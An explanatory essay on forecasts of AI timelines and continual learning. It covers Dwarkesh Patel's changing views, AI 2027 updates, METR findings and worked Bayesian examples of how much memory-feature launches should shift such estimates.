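Patel returned to the subject in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were spending heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel thought this was hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI was near, because most of that training would be wasted if models would soon learn on the job, and AGI was not close if they wouldn't.

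Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model to do it. Patel points out that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it isn't worth building a training program for every small task in every laboratory. He accepts that companies should teach models common skills, such as browsing, once and in advance, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job consists of tasks specific to one workplace.

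Patel expected continual learning to develop the way in-context learning had. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning was powerful, and developers were still improving it five years later. He predicted that in 2026 some company would probably release a feature it called continual learning, and that this would be real progress. Reaching human level might then take another 5 to 10 years. Counting from 2026, that would be 2031 to 2036, which puts his earlier date of 2032 near the early end.

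He also doubted that the first company to make progress would pull far ahead of its rivals. They would get clues about how the feature worked by using it, and would soon copy it. Learning from deployment would probably also have diminishing returns, since the millionth copy of an AI consultant is unlikely to see much that the others have missed.

Some people answered that companies only needed to build an automated AI researcher, whose copies could then work out how to learn from experience. Patel found this "super implausible" because people had failed for decades to find an algorithm for this kind of learning, and he didn't see how a system without a child's ability to learn would find one.

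A commenter below the essay defended the order of events in AI 2027, arguing that the automated researchers would only need to speed up ordinary research, not learn like children. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, and AI takes over nearly all programming within a few years, the remaining 5 to 15 years of research might take only one to three.

The reply adds that many copies of a model could learn a job together even if each one learned poorly. They could collect data from tens of thousands of workplaces, build practice tasks from it and retrain the shared model. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn the job sooner. This wouldn't work for some tasks, such as winning a war, because an AI can't fight a thousand wars for practice.

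### The continual learning overhang

An overhang exists when a big advance is missing only one part, so that supplying it would bring the advance suddenly. In early 2026, an essay on the forum LessWrong argued that AI might have an overhang in continual learning. Models already have vast knowledge in their weights and learn quickly from their context windows. The essay suggested that if developers connected the two, the path to AGI might be shorter than most people assumed.

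The essay compares this with the reasoning models of late 2024. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. That length doubled about every seven months for six years, then about every four or five months from 2024. Many people credit reinforcement learning for the faster growth. Continual learning might speed it up again, because models on long tasks lose information each time they summarize their work.

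The evidence came from Google's experimental designs, Titans and Hope. In one test, a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. It lost much of the first language when it started the second using ordinary in-context learning. When researchers added three levels of memory that updated at different speeds, it did nearly as well on both as if it had learned each alone.

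A reader objected that the main shortage might be data. Books and PDFs rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so a model trained on them may not learn to improve that way, whatever its design. Companies could collect better data, but it would be expensive.

Later evidence also fits Patel's gradual picture better than a sudden release. Charlie O'Neill, who builds models at a company smaller than OpenAI, described his experience with small, frequent updates for one firm or one task in a September 2026 discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to 张's Chinese account of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a model began to lose general abilities after hundreds of these updates. Updates by reinforcement learning did less damage because they changed the weights very little, but for the same reason they taught the model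 little that was new.

Millidge added that a model trained indefinitely from the same starting point eventually stops improving, which is why companies keep training new ones. All three expected the time between releases to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and then an hour, and said continual learning would really be solved only at that point. AI 2027 describes a similar path. Schulman thought that within three or four years AI might outperform the best human experts at all work done on a computer.

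### Forecasts in the second half of 2026

In August 2026, two months after OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory, the AI 2027 team wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. They forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. They estimated the date in three ways: from AI companies' revenue, from METR's task lengths, and from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at these companies work because of AI.

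They preferred to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI had doubled programmers' speed (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. As a check, the team compared events with their 2025 scenario and found that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

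None of these methods measures memory directly. If better memory made AI more useful to programmers, uplift would rise and the forecast would move earlier, whatever the feature was called. A memory feature that helped people plan holidays but not write software would leave the forecast unchanged.

The big changes came in November. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, mostly because it used AI in its research. The blogger invertedpassion points out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic kept many of the figures out of the public report and had an interest in appearing to accelerate because it was about to sell shares.

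Forecasters nevertheless took the report seriously. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI 2027 team's timelines shortened dramatically. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also complains that many people are only now making changes they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their acceleration.

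Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence, AI that beats the best people in every field, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, there could be superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

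Others changed their views less or not at all. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave AI about a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's middle estimate for the automation of all work was 2040. Rich Sutton has long wanted agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital, he said in October that language models amounted to about a quarter of intelligence.

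### Whether any release changed an estimate

Several of these forecasts came out within a few months of a major memory release, so readers can check whether the release was among the forecasters' reasons.

| Memory release | Forecast soon afterward | Main basis for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uses chat history, April 2025 | Patel, June 2025: even odds of learning on the job by 2032 | His own attempts to use models for his podcast |
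| Claude's daily summary for Team plans, September 2025 | Khoja, October 2025: even odds of a score above 95% by the end of 2028 | A review of each ability that models lacked |
| Claude's daily summary for Max and Pro plans, October 2025 | Patel, December 2025: human-level continual learning after 5 to 10 more years | Companies' spending on training for separate skills |
| ChatGPT's rebuilt memory, June 2026 | AI 2027 team, August 2026: slightly shorter timelines | Coding uplift, revenue and task length |

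None of the four forecasts is based on the release before it. Khoja and Hiscott quote Altman on memory, but as a sign that companies were working on the problem. Patel lengthened his timelines in the months around ChatGPT's April 2025 upgrade because his tools had disappointed him. Some people may have changed their minds about a release without publishing new numbers, and four cases are too few to rule that out.

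Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, comes closest to a verdict on the memory products. He still thought AI could not do whole jobs as well as people as long as it had to pass text files from one session to the next.

### How much a release should count

A release should change a belief only to the extent that it was more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that continual learning will be "solved within three years", meaning that AI will learn a job from experience about as well as a person. This probability and all those below are invented for illustration.

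A company then launches a better memory feature. If the problem is going to be solved within three years, such a launch was 95% likely this year. If it isn't, the launch was still 90% likely, because customers want assistants that remember them. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 31%

Now suppose that researchers instead publish a strong result on a test of learning. After six months as an order coordinator, an AI system handles unfamiliar kinds of order much better than a fresh copy of itself, and the advantage lasts through a month of other work. Perhaps such a result was 60% likely this year if the problem is close to a solution, and 15% likely if it is not:

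(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.180 / 0.285 ≈ 63%

The launch multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, while the test result multiplies them by 4. It would take about 26 launches to match one test result, even if each launch were independent evidence. Companies copy one another's features, so the second and third launches are weaker evidence than the first.

Anyone who would raise their estimate after a strong result should also lower it if the year ends without one. With the same numbers, 30% would fall to about 17%:

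(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.120 / 0.715 ≈ 17%

This assumes that somebody ran the test. If nobody did, the lack of a result says much less about the technology.

A launch can deserve more weight if it comes with measurements. But OpenAI's scores for its memory systems measured how well ChatGPT used stored information, which would probably have improved whether or not human-like learning was near. Comparing an experienced assistant with a fresh one would provide better evidence.

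Customers' behavior might also provide evidence. A programmer can currently start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. Patel predicts that once models improve through use, switching to another company's model will be like firing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement. But perfect recall alone could also make it hard to switch, as Big Technology points out. A firm could test for this by exporting all of its assistant's notes to a rival assistant. If the rival then did the work equally well, the first assistant's advantage came from its notes.

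### Progress without long-term memory

Being right about memory may not be enough to predict when transformative AI will arrive. In 2026, models with frozen weights did things that many people had expected to require much more human-like learning. An OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems each with a million-dollar prize. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

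AI also took on a growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of programming agents from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 worth a day by the end.

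One reading is that memory was never the bottleneck. Greenblatt had written in 2025 that on most useful tasks, models failed for other reasons, such as getting confused or carrying out plans poorly. Mowshowitz and Lambert had also expected large effects without any breakthrough in continual learning. If frozen weights had been the main obstacle to research, they should have held back better models too, yet Claude's estimated share of the work rose more than 26-fold in six months.

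The other reading is that these tasks need little long-term memory. A mathematical problem comes fully stated, much of the relevant literature is in the model's training data, and a computer can check the proof. The model doesn't have to spend six months learning a particular mathematician's preferences. Patel thinks much AI research is similar, because researchers can quickly measure whether a change helps, for example by testing how well a model predicts unseen text. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but still can't be his video editor.

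This explains the mathematics well but Anthropic's figure less well, because research at one company depends on a lot of local knowledge, such as which experiments have failed and how the internal tools behave. Much of that knowledge is written down in code and records, though, and the supervisors know the rest. The most likely explanation is that a strong model with good notes can do a large part of a job when most of the knowledge it needs is in text. That is less than a human colleague does but more than Patel expected in 2025.

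Patel still thinks that poor learning makes models less useful at work, but he no longer thinks it must be fixed before AI research can take off. He now thinks that automated research could make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and produce systems that are generally capable in the way people are. He had called a similar argument implausible eleven months earlier.

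### From memory to transformative AI

The effect of a memory milestone on timelines therefore depends on how much AI can do without it. Continuing the invented example, suppose transformative AI is 60% likely by some date if continual learning is solved within three years. The table shows the overall chance under three assumptions about what happens if it isn't solved.

| Chance of transformative AI if continual learning is not solved | At the start | After a launch | After a strong test result |
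|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (memory is essential) | 22% | 22% | 40% |
| 30% (memory helps) | 39% | 39% | 49% |
| 60% (memory makes no difference) | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The launch changes the overall chance by less than one percentage point in every row. The strong test result adds 18 points if memory is essential, 10 if it helps and none if it makes no difference.

A person can also move between rows. Someone in the top row might move to the middle one if they decided, after the mathematical results and METR's report, that AI could achieve a lot without long-term memory. Their estimate would rise from 22% to 39%, almost as much as if they had seen the strong test result, even though their opinion of AI memory had not changed.
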